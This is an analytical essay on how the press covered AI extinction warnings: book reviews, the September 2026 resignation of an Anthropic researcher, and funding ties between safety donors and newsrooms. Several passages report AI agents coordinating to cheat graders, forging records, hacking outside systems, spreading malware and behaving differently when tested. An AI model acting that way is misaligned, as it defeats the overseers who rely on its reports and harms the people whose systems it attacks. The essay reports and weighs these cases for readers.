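Ball, McLauchlan and Arc, which takes the book seriously, also mention the Harry Potter stories. The detail is funny and true, and editors have good reason to keep it. But it makes the warning sound like one man's fantasy, when the 2023 statement had shown that some of the field's most cited scientists shared the basic worry.

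The New York Times covered the book twice. Mowshowitz, who supports the book, considered a profile by Roose basic but fair and mostly accurate. He was harsher about other coverage in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*, where he complained that New Scientist's reviewer called the arguments fatally flawed without showing why, beyond a dispute about what "wanting" means.

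The other Times piece was a review by Stephen Marche, which Simanaitis (2025) quotes at some length. Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual and reported a complaint that "doomerism" fails to define words like "intelligence" and "superintelligence". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the book defines "superintelligence" on page 4 and "intelligence" on page 20. Marche was reporting what critics say about doomerism in general, but most readers would assume that a review of this book meant this book. Chilson's attack on the book's definition of intelligence is further evidence that it contains one.

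The Post's reviewer found the arguments "belabored" and the fables too plentiful, but didn't dispute any of the steps in the excerpt. The review ends by saying that AI is here and can't be undone, which is beside the point because the authors want to prevent a system that doesn't exist yet. Some people who agree with the book also found it painful to read, so complaints about style aren't always an attempt to dodge the argument. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper's piece in The Argument, opens with the sensible rule that the only question that matters about a claim like this one is whether it is true, though a reviewer may be tempted to reflect on the author or the cultural moment instead.

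### News pages and opinion pages

Coverage in 2025 explained extinction risk more fully than coverage in 2023, but much of the improvement may come from comparing book reviews with news stories. A reviewer gets several hundred words to discuss one argument, whereas a reporter covering an open letter has to say who signed it, what they want and who disagrees. A fair comparison would set news stories from 2023 against those from 2025, and the 2025 book reviews against the long essays of 2023.

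Opinion writers had more freedom than news reporters, and their work was more uneven. Yudkowsky's essay and Chilson's review contain more reasoning about extinction than the BBC's news report, while Watkins's review contains almost none. In their news reports, Metz and Vallance both told readers that experts disagreed, and neither tried to explain the warnings by the personalities of the people who gave them.

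### Claims that events have overtaken

Some of the sceptical claims in this coverage have held up poorly. McLauchlan reassured readers in October 2025 that AI progress might plateau, but AI kept improving over the following year. He and Chilson both described language models as tools with no agency. In a look back on the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. These writers have an interest in making this sound alarming, but the behaviour they describe is very hard to reconcile with Chilson's claim, made only months earlier, that such software has "no ability to act in the world".

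Narayanan's 2023 remark that AI was nowhere near capable enough is also less convincing now. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a national government. The argument Narayanan later made with Kapoor holds up better because it doesn't depend on limits to AI's abilities.

The events of 2026 support only part of the argument behind the warnings. They support its first step, that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, and they weaken the claim that AI only predicts. They provide little evidence for the third step, because the agents weren't superintelligent and people could still shut them down. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it couldn't comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. That cautious statement looks reasonable given events so far, but MIRI's claim that such a system would kill everyone remains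 untested.

Few reviewers have gone back to correct themselves, but one at the newsletter Changing Lanes did. The review, *Book Review*, had argued that the book never shows why a capable AI would come to want anything. When reposting it, the writer added a note about an Anthropic experiment in which AI models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would get a transcript's author punished, but 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. The models may only have been imitating lenient human graders, but the writer thought readers should know that the objection had weakened.

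## The September 2026 resignation at Anthropic and its coverage

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The posts were too short to explain much of the reasoning behind this warning, so readers depended on reporters for it, as they had with the one-sentence statement of 2023.

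### The first week

The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) dates the posts to Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) to "late Tuesday". Coxon's first post went up at 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco, which was 1:04 a.m. on Wednesday in London, according to the time encoded in its X identification number.

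The Wall Street Journal published the story first, in an exclusive by Amrith Ramkumar, who had already spoken to Coxon. The exclusive, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, appeared 18 minutes before the thread, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied on X 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Two of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, agreed with Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Fortune had published *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) by Wednesday morning. That day Coxon spoke to Axios, and Geoffrey Hinton told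 the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban "out-of-control" model development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As paddo points out, Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training.

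Some apparent responses to Coxon's thread came before it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that this "is a time that calls for extreme caution" in a blog post published on the Sunday, and the Journal's exclusive already quotes that line. Paddo quotes it too, but lists Pachocki among the insiders who answered the thread. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also introduced their bill to ban superintelligence the week before, according to the Journal.

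Hubinger's estimate was for "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but paddo's own summary gives it as "over 10% this decade", which would mean by 2030. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade but gave no probability. A reader who combines the two statements gets a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, a figure neither man gave.

### Three years, four months or six weeks

Coxon said he had spent "the last three years doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic". The AP report keeps the ambiguous "both", but Fortune ran the same AP story, by Huamani, under a headline that gave Coxon three years at "the lab", implying that he had spent them all at Anthropic.

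Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares, and he left two months short of that, which is consistent with his figure. So is his statement to the Journal that he had moved from OpenAI "earlier this year". If he was counting precisely, he had spent about two years and eight months at OpenAI. Paddo also reports a claim by the Daily Caller, a conservative website, that he joined in July, and says that critics put his stay at six weeks. Neither fits the vesting dates. The four-month figure rests on Coxon's own word, but it is specific and Anthropic could easily contradict it.

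His short stay limits what he could have seen at Anthropic more than it weakens his warning. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety but worried that competition would force it to. That seems hard to reconcile with his first post, in which he said that neither company was "acting responsibly". He probably meant that the race itself is irresponsible, however carefully a company takes part in it.

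Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline. A whistleblower normally exposes wrongdoing that outsiders couldn't see. South Korea's Yonhap news agency reports that Coxon accepted "doomer" but said he was not a whistleblower (권, 2026, *AI 멸망론 불지른 콕슨*).

### Views are not readers

The Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's thread with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning drew about 1 million views. Coxon's thread had more than 100 million views within days and 169 million by 13 September.

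These are counts of how often X displayed a post. One person who scrolls past a post on a phone and again on a laptop can add two views without reading it. The AP nevertheless reported that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg wrote of "over 100 million accounts".

Coxon's first post had 169 times as many views as Sharma's but only 33 times as many reposts, with 164,000 by 13 September against about 5,000 in the first 48 hours for Sharma's. X displayed Coxon's post about 1,000 times for every repost, and Sharma's about 200 times. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that X's recommendation software and links from elsewhere brought Coxon's post more views than deliberate sharing did.

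These figures don't measure how much the press wrote. Sharma's post got a million views, and reporters also covered him. CNN (2026) wrote about that week's departures from AI companies, Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four senior people who were "loud quitting", and Manthorpe (2026), a broadcast technology correspondent, asked in a headline, *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?* Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 was major news without a viral post.

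The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of AI incidents, which is drawn from news reports, has an entry on Coxon titled *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a count of articles about him. Anyone with access to a news archive such as GDELT could compare the first week's articles on Leike, Sharma and Coxon. Until someone does, paddo's claim that Coxon had "28 times the reach" of Leike can be applied only to X, not to news coverage.

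### Why this warning spread

The first of Lichtenberg's two explanations is that Americans had turned against the data centres that run AI, and so were ready to hear the worst about the industry. Polls showed opinion shifting to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, were moving to pause or restrict construction.

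The timing is evidence against this explanation of the view counts. Leike's post drew six times as many views as Sharma's, although Leike posted when organised opposition barely existed and Sharma posted just as opinion was turning. Leike was better known, and Sharma's letter was vaguer. It ran to two pages with footnotes, warned of "interconnected crises" beyond AI, and ended with a plan to study poetry. But if the content of a warning can outweigh the public mood there, it can in Coxon's case too. Hostility to data centres seems a better explanation of the politicians' response, since they had voters who were already angry about AI.

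Lichtenberg's second explanation is an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they come across it, so they repeat it, and others then come across it more often. The claim may be true or false. Even people who reason well can be caught in a related process, the information cascade. Suppose each person's private judgment about a warning is right 60% of the time. If the first two people to speak agree, a third who privately thinks otherwise should still side with them, because two judgments outweigh one. So should everyone after that. A thousand people can then agree because of two opinions, and the chance that they are all wrong is 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.6²), or 31%.

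Some of what happened fits, since most of the people who reposted the thread had no way to check it. Hubinger does not fit well, because he studies the problem for a living and can't have got the idea from Coxon's posts. His agreement is therefore stronger evidence than another repost, though it is still one man's estimate.

The larger difficulty is that a cascade can start from almost anything. The cascade explanation shows how a post can reach an enormous audience, but not why Coxon's did and Sharma's didn't. Lichtenberg accepts this and says the trigger may be as mundane as the timing of an algorithm. The explanation is hard to test because it would fit equally well if Sharma's post had spread widely and Coxon's hadn't.

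Paddo thinks the replies made the difference, since colleagues had usually stayed silent after earlier resignations. He borrows the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's term "preference cascade", in which people who have hidden a belief admit it once others do. The timing fits Hubinger, who replied within an hour and a half, but not Amodei. The thread had over 115 million views when Axios published its interview, about two-thirds of what it had reached by the day he spoke to CNN. The belief also wasn't much of a secret, since company leaders, including Amodei, had warned of rogue AI for years, and several had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

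In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, puts more weight on what AI had done that year. He thinks that OpenAI's mathematical results and its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face had made people more receptive to warnings than they were before. The timing fits, since Leike and Sharma both posted before that attack, which OpenAI disclosed in July. But more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter that same month asking the US government to support tools for pacing development, and Lichtenberg says it had nothing like the effect of the resignation.

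The letter had no single author to interview, and in July the public didn't yet know how large the attack had been. By September reporters had a named insider who had given up money, a second insider who gave a number, and recent incidents to cite. That combination seems the most likely explanation, but one case isn't enough to determine how much each part contributed.

### What each outlet told its readers

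As before, "stated" in the table below means that a claim appears with some reason for it. The Journal, AP and Axios items are short news reports. The other three are opinion pieces, and the table describes the case each makes in its opening: Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in The Nation; Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, in The Intercept; and the science writer Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in Prospect. The New York Times row relies on the technology writer Karl Bode's hostile description of a podcast in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), so its arguments have no marks.

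| Outlet | Frame | People quoted | Checklist arguments | Accelerationists heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Insiders fear a race they can't control | Coxon, Sam Altman, Pachocki | Companies can't stop alone: stated. Unverifiable goals, resisting correction, a pause: in passing | No; one clause on the economic case for light regulation |
| AP, on PBS | An employee accuses two rivals of putting the race before safety | Coxon's posts, an earlier Anthropic statement | Loss of control and the race between companies: in passing | No; one clause on the government's wish to beat China |
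| Axios | A man gives up money to speak | Coxon | Unverifiable goals: stated. Companies can't stop alone: stated | No; Coxon calls some fear of China excessive |
| The Nation | Rogue agents are a warning, so regulate | Ajeya Cotra, Mowshowitz, Coxon, Hubinger | Unverifiable goals: stated, through the summer's incidents | Not in the opening |
| The Intercept | Talk of extinction is a convenient distraction | Hubinger, unnamed | Both present-harms arguments: stated | Not in the opening |
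| Prospect | The industry imposed this story | Coxon, Hubinger, Hinton, Emily Bender | Exaggerated talk of AI's powers serves the industry: stated | Not in the opening |
| New York Times podcast | A brave "rebellion", by Bode's account | — | — | — |

Axios's report was shorter than the Journal's, but it had the best explanation of why nobody can verify an AI system's goals. Coxon told Axios that models know when they are being tested and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That gives readers a concrete reason not to assume that good behaviour in tests is genuine.

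All three news reports leave out the second extinction argument, as Cade Metz did in his 2023 interview with Hinton. The Journal reports Coxon's fear that self-improving systems "could advance enough to refuse commands", but doesn't explain why they would. Without that explanation, readers may well conclude that the fear comes from films.

None of the three quotes an accelerationist. The argument about a rival country, which was missing from all six articles on accelerationists discussed earlier, appears here only as a background fact about competition. Readers learn that the government wants to beat China, but not why some people think losing would be worse than the danger Coxon describes. This may be partly because no good quotation was available, though many accelerationists would have spoken to a reporter. Paddo mentions a remark attributed to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company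 Nvidia, calling the thread "outlandish", but couldn't find a source for it and left it out.

Lennard and Lichtenberg draw opposite conclusions from hostility to data centres. Lennard finds it suspicious that executives warned of extinction just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing, and thinks the warnings distract from that opposition. Lichtenberg thinks the opposition helped the warning spread. A count of data-centre stories before and after 8 September would help show who is right. Lennard also suggests that talk of doom may attract investors, but notes in the same passage that AI shares had fallen that week.

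### Criticisms of the coverage

Bode mainly objects that Coxon and others provided "zero evidence". In Bode's account, the press relied on the word of a man who had been at Anthropic for four months when it told the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone.

The charge about awareness is misplaced. The Journal, the AP and Axios do not report that any AI is conscious, and the argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on AI being conscious. Futrelle even tells readers that AI agents can't feel excitement. There was also evidence that companies were losing control of their systems. METR, an independent evaluator, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated it.

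But Bode is right that evidence of agents escaping a test isn't evidence that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and the early reports barely distinguish the two. The Journal wrote that the hacks showed how AI can "adopt nefarious goals". Anthropic attributed its incidents to human mistakes in setting up the tests, and said nothing showed its models pursuing goals of their own. Companies have reasons to prefer that explanation, but the exclusive should have included it. Bode also says that Coxon had already made a small fortune. Axios had reported that he gave up his Anthropic shares and kept his stake in OpenAI.

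The media critic Jeff Jarvis attacked the Journal as credulous over a later profile of Coxon, which the Hindustan Times ran in India as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic and Became the Face of AI Safety* (2026). The profile's material soon spread to other outlets. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, opens with Robert Oppenheimer watching the first atomic test, then describes Coxon's school and his father's professorship in medieval German literature. Details like these make a warning seem weighty without giving anyone a reason to believe it, much as Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter stories made his warnings seem silly. But the Journal also quoted a former colleague, Will DePue, who called Coxon simply a "normal researcher", and a credulous reporter would probably have left that out.

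Philip Ball extends the complaint from one man to the whole industry. He found that reporters did "remarkably" little to question where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make AI know best. He cites the linguist Bender on how news coverage determines who counts as an expert. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's figure on *Newsnight*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, said only, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked how anyone arrives at 10% and what would raise or lower the number.

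Ball's alternative is weaker. He thinks the real answer to the industry is about how it frames the subject, "not about the numbers or probabilities". But whether a claim that something may kill everyone is well founded doesn't depend on who frames it. He also calls Hubinger a foot soldier, which understates the role of someone who leads research on the problem in dispute. Lambert's version is more persuasive. He accepts that people at the laboratories have been "right again and again" about what AI would be able to do, but thinks they work in an almost religious atmosphere that distorts their judgment about what comes next.

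Several outlets thought the coordination with the Journal discredited the warning. On 10 September, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story "Just Got a Lot More Complicated". Besides the 18 minutes, sceptics had noticed that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day.

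Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and sees no conspiracy in it. He suspects that Coxon told safety campaigners in advance and asked them to spread the word, and perhaps reached some politicians too. The Sanders post that Lambert links to went up 15 hours after the thread, the next morning in Washington, which suggests that Sanders was reacting to the thread rather than posting by prior agreement. Giving one newspaper an interview in advance is also ordinary practice, and companies routinely do it for product launches. It shows that Coxon wanted attention, but has no bearing on whether he is right. The Journal could still have said in a sentence that he had arranged the timing.

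Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Reporters can't supply the main answer, because the experts don't have it. But they could have explained how Coxon thinks a self-improving AI would lead to everyone's death, which parts of that account other researchers dispute, and what would be lost by slowing down. The three news reports contain little on the first of these and nothing on the other two.

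### Whether later reports explained more

A week after the resignation, the Beijing magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) published a longer report, *27岁天才，突然辞职* (2026) ("27-year-old genius suddenly resigns"), which explains Coxon's reasoning in much more detail. He reasoned that as AI does more of the work of building the next AI, progress could speed itself up. People would then face a new system before they understood the last one, and would have less time each round for safety research and regulation. He wanted the companies to agree on a pace, and at least to limit how far AI improves itself.

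The magazine then describes that summer's events in enough detail for readers to judge them. OpenAI's agents turned a cache in the company's software into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and used cryptographic signatures to prevent impersonation. About 7% of the records contained successfully forged entries, because the agents wrongly believed that an automatic grader would check how they had found their answers. One of Anthropic's models uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

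The article also gives the other side, reporting that OpenAI had told the agents to practise hacking and had switched off some of the protections in its real products. Anthropic's models mostly mistook the real internet for a simulation, though one suspected that its target was real and carried on. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, cautions in the article that saying a model "tries" to do something is shorthand and doesn't imply human intentions. These details could give readers reasons to be either more or less worried.

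The improvement seems to come more from length and a week's delay than from gradual learning by the press, because later coverage didn't continue it. The Journal's 17 September profile turned to Coxon's life. On Fox News, Coxon discussed whether President Trump could make a deal with China and agreed with Trump that predictions of climate doom had gone too far, which gave Bode another reason to call Coxon unreliable. As of early December, the latest long article about Coxon seems to be Ball's from 7 October, which is mostly about who gets to tell the story.

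General-interest coverage largely left to newsletters a dispute that would have helped readers judge Coxon, over how far AI can speed up its own improvement. Suppose a new model takes twelve months to build and each model halves the time the next one needs. The gaps are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations fit into two years, which is roughly the runaway Coxon fears. Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which people still have to allocate money and computers, and AI remains weak at some kinds of reasoning. If four of the twelve months go on work that AI can't speed up, and the other eight keep halving, the gaps are 12, 8, 6 and 5 months, and they never fall below four.

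Lambert doesn't put numbers on it, and neither does Coxon in his interviews that week. But a reporter could have asked both men which parts of the work AI can't yet do, and how quickly that list is shrinking. Readers could check their answers within a year or two, long before anyone learns whether Hubinger's 10% estimate was right.

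## Money and affiliations behind sources and newsrooms

Jacob Coxon's remaining stake in OpenAI is a financial tie, and reporters and readers can find many others in grant databases, contracts and court filings. A record of a payment doesn't prove that the money changed what anybody wrote or said.

Money can also affect coverage without changing anyone's mind. Suppose six researchers work on each side of a question, and a foundation that favors one side then hires ten more who already agree with it. A reporter looking for a quotation will now find sixteen people on that side and six on the other.

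### The funders Weiss-Blatt wants named

Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that reporters quote warnings of an AI catastrophe but rarely mention effective altruism and rationalism, the two movements she sees behind them. She wants readers to know about three donors whose money, she says, is responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud. She adds that the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

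Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is warning about AI risk, what ideas shaped the warning, and who pays for the work. She doesn't ask them to denounce the warnings.

Weiss-Blatt's complaint is plausible for short news reports, and Horváthová noticed the same omission in five British articles. The complaint fits longer pieces less well. Watkins's review described Eliezer Yudkowsky's wealthy admirers at length, and in November 2023 some reporters greatly exaggerated effective altruism's role at OpenAI. Weiss-Blatt doesn't count how many articles name the movements, so her essay can't show how common the omission is.

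Some of her own evidence suggests that editors would print frightening stories even without help from donors, simply because those stories attract readers. A Guardian writer said his article on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as the one on its best cases. An essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

Funding matters more when an article reports only a source's judgement than when it gives an argument, because readers can assess an argument without knowing who paid for it. Whether training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose, for example, doesn't depend on who funded the research. But a reader who sees only Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate has to decide how far to trust him, and his employer and income are relevant to that decision. Readers therefore need this information most in short articles, which have the least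 room for it.

### TESCREAL

Émile Torres thinks reporters miss something larger, an ideology shared by many people who fear AI and many who build it. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, calls it TESCREAL, a label that Torres devised with Timnit Gebru. The letters stand for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- transhumanism, the aim of using technology to improve human bodies and minds;
- Extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s;
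- singularitarianism, the belief that superintelligence will transform the world and that people should help bring this about;
- cosmism, in its modern form, the hope that intelligence will spread through space;
- rationalism;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, the view that the interests of the vast number of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now.

According to Torres, these ideas share the goal of a "cosmic posthuman utopia" in which people's digital successors fill the universe. Torres says that every major company in the race to superintelligence grew out of this movement, and that profit became an important motive only after ChatGPT's release. The companies warn that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Torres replies that a superintelligence with the goals the movement wants would probably also end the human species, by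 replacing it. If Torres is right, news stories that frame the debate as safety against speed leave out what the safe outcome is supposed to be.

Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and knows many of its leading figures. Oliver Habryka, who is still in the movement and runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Weiss-Blatt quotes this as a boast about the influence of the people who fear AI. But it supports Torres's account more than her own, because she sharply separates optimists who build AI from "doomsayers" who want to stop them.

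The label also covers people who disagree about whether to speed AI up or halt it, which is the subject of most news stories. Torres counts Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, as part of the same movement that produced the companies he wants to stop. A reader can therefore infer very little about someone's position on this question from their membership in the movement. An interest in space settlement also doesn't show that a particular person would welcome human extinction. A reporter can ask them directly what should happen to ordinary people if everything goes well, and the answers would probably vary widely.

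Concern about extinction also extends well beyond these communities. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to it after long careers in machine learning, and Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders, who rarely agree, both expressed alarm in September 2026. Some of them may have picked up the idea from effective altruists or rationalists.

### The same questions for accelerationists

Weiss-Blatt's three questions apply equally well to people who want AI sooner. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he could lose money if governments slow them down. A foundation that funds people who warn about AI doesn't usually get any of that money back.

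The contrast isn't always so clear. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, according to *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Under Andreessen's "Baptists and bootleggers" argument, safety rules that Anthropic could afford and smaller rivals couldn't would raise the value of that investment. A worldwide ban would probably wipe out much of it. Critics who say a donor profits from fear should therefore specify which policy the donor supports.

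Nobody seems to have counted how often articles tell readers about accelerationists' financial interests. Vicsek and colleagues counted quoted sources who had a stake in the product under discussion, but their count doesn't show how often articles disclosed that stake. The profiles of effective accelerationists discussed earlier mostly left out the funding of Guillaume Verdon's company. Reporters have been more thorough when financial interests were the main subject of the story, as with David Sacks's investments.

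The same is true of the other side. Nine days after Coxon resigned, the conservative Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). But a reader who sees only a two-line quotation from Andreessen or a safety campaigner doesn't benefit from an investigation published elsewhere.

### Who pays for reporting on AI

Some of the donors Weiss-Blatt names also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, trains reporters for three months and places them in newsrooms for nine months. The center's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Partner newsrooms include NPR, CBS News, Fortune and USA Today.

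Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 in grants to the center since 2022. Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), gave 89% of this, and Tallinn gave 8%.

Such totals need checking. 凤凰网 repeats a Fox News figure of just over $4.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a fifth of what Manifund lists. Manifund's total includes six small gifts totaling $28,650, the amount the Tarbell Center says it returned in September 2026 to protest Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Bankman-Fried.

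The Tarbell Center's director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls, one between donors and the center and another between the center and newsrooms. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds that the center names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that people at three host organisations told Semafor that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. None of these accounts includes a case of a donor changing a fellow's article.

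The firewalls don't cover how reporters are selected and trained. Tarbell tests and interviews applicants before the newsrooms meet them, and designs the course they take. It says it looks for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces the record of a $999,000 grant for the fellowship, which the funder classed under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". A funder with that aim can achieve it through the choice and training of reporters, without asking to see their drafts.

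In October 2026 Tarbell promised $10 million for newsrooms and AI reporting projects by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. The first grant, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Roose's articles on *AI 2027* and on Yudkowsky appeared long before that grant. Newton, however, had been on the panel that judged Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, according to a call for applications that Creative Writing News reposted. There is no sign that he judged his own application, but listeners would probably want to know that he has both judged grants for Tarbell and received one.

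Other camps and companies pay for journalism too.

| Who pays | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and others | Tarbell Center | $26.0 million, 2022–26 |
| Ford Foundation | Pulitzer Center's AI training for 1,000 journalists | $525,000, 2024–26 |
| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships for newsrooms | $10 million pledged in September 2026, half of it in product credits |
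| OpenAI | American Journalism Project, which supports local news | $8 million pledged in July 2026, including $3 million in credits |

The Ford Foundation is unusually open about wanting to refocus debate on "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios", which is the position of critics who focus on AI's present harms. The Pulitzer Center, which Ford funds, agrees, since its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The argument for telling readers who pays Tarbell's fellows also applies to the Pulitzer Center's fellows.

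OpenAI's money mostly helps newsrooms survive and use AI, rather than report on it. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that OpenAI is the only funder of the latest round. An OpenAI executive told Axios that such partnerships serve the company's mission and aren't "commercial imperatives" (*OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). A newsroom that depends on OpenAI's credits may still hesitate to offend the company.

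A journalist's ties can bring knowledge as well as bias. Torres names only three journalists as understanding the TESCREAL movement. One is Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, a Tarbell publication. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Another is Kelsey Piper, whose article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared in The Argument, which had received $1 million from Coefficient Giving for journalism on progress and economic growth.

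### What disclosure rules ask for

Most of the rules are voluntary, and many were written for nonprofit newsrooms. Under the American Press Institute's principles, newsrooms keep editorial control, don't let funders review articles before publication, and never accept conclusions a funder has chosen. The standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News require a firewall between news decisions and all sources of revenue, and AJI has adopted them for its Washington news site, NOTUS.

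Those rules restrain funders, but readers of a particular article learn nothing from them. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* goes further and recommends that any story mentioning a donor identify it as one, even if the website lists its donors elsewhere.

Even that recommendation does not cover money paid to the writer. The New York Times announced on 17 November 2026 that it had hired Jasmine Sun to write about AI for its opinion pages. The next day, Anthropic set the price for its first public sale of shares, and the Times published Sun's article about what Anthropic's employees believe. Earlier that year, Sun had received $50,000 from Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation. Omidyar Network had bought Anthropic shares for $1.5 million in 2024, and they were worth more than $55 million when public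 trading began.

The article disclosed none of this, according to 凤凰网, relaying a report by the American website ZeroHedge. Omidyar Network says its journalists in residence have complete editorial freedom, and 凤凰网 found no direct evidence of interference. The article was also not simply promotional, since it questioned whether Anthropic could keep to its safety mission once it had shareholders. But the newspaper could have explained the tie in one sentence. A rule that writers must declare recent income from anyone with a stake in their subject would have required that disclosure.

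### One article and its ties

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story, not about the reporting. NBC then added a disclosure.

| Person or organisation | Tie in public records | What NBC told readers |
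|---|---|---|
| The reporter | Tarbell paid the salary | Nothing at first, then disclosed |
| Future of Life Institute, a subject of the story | Gave Tarbell $150,000 | Nothing at first, then disclosed that it helps fund Tarbell |
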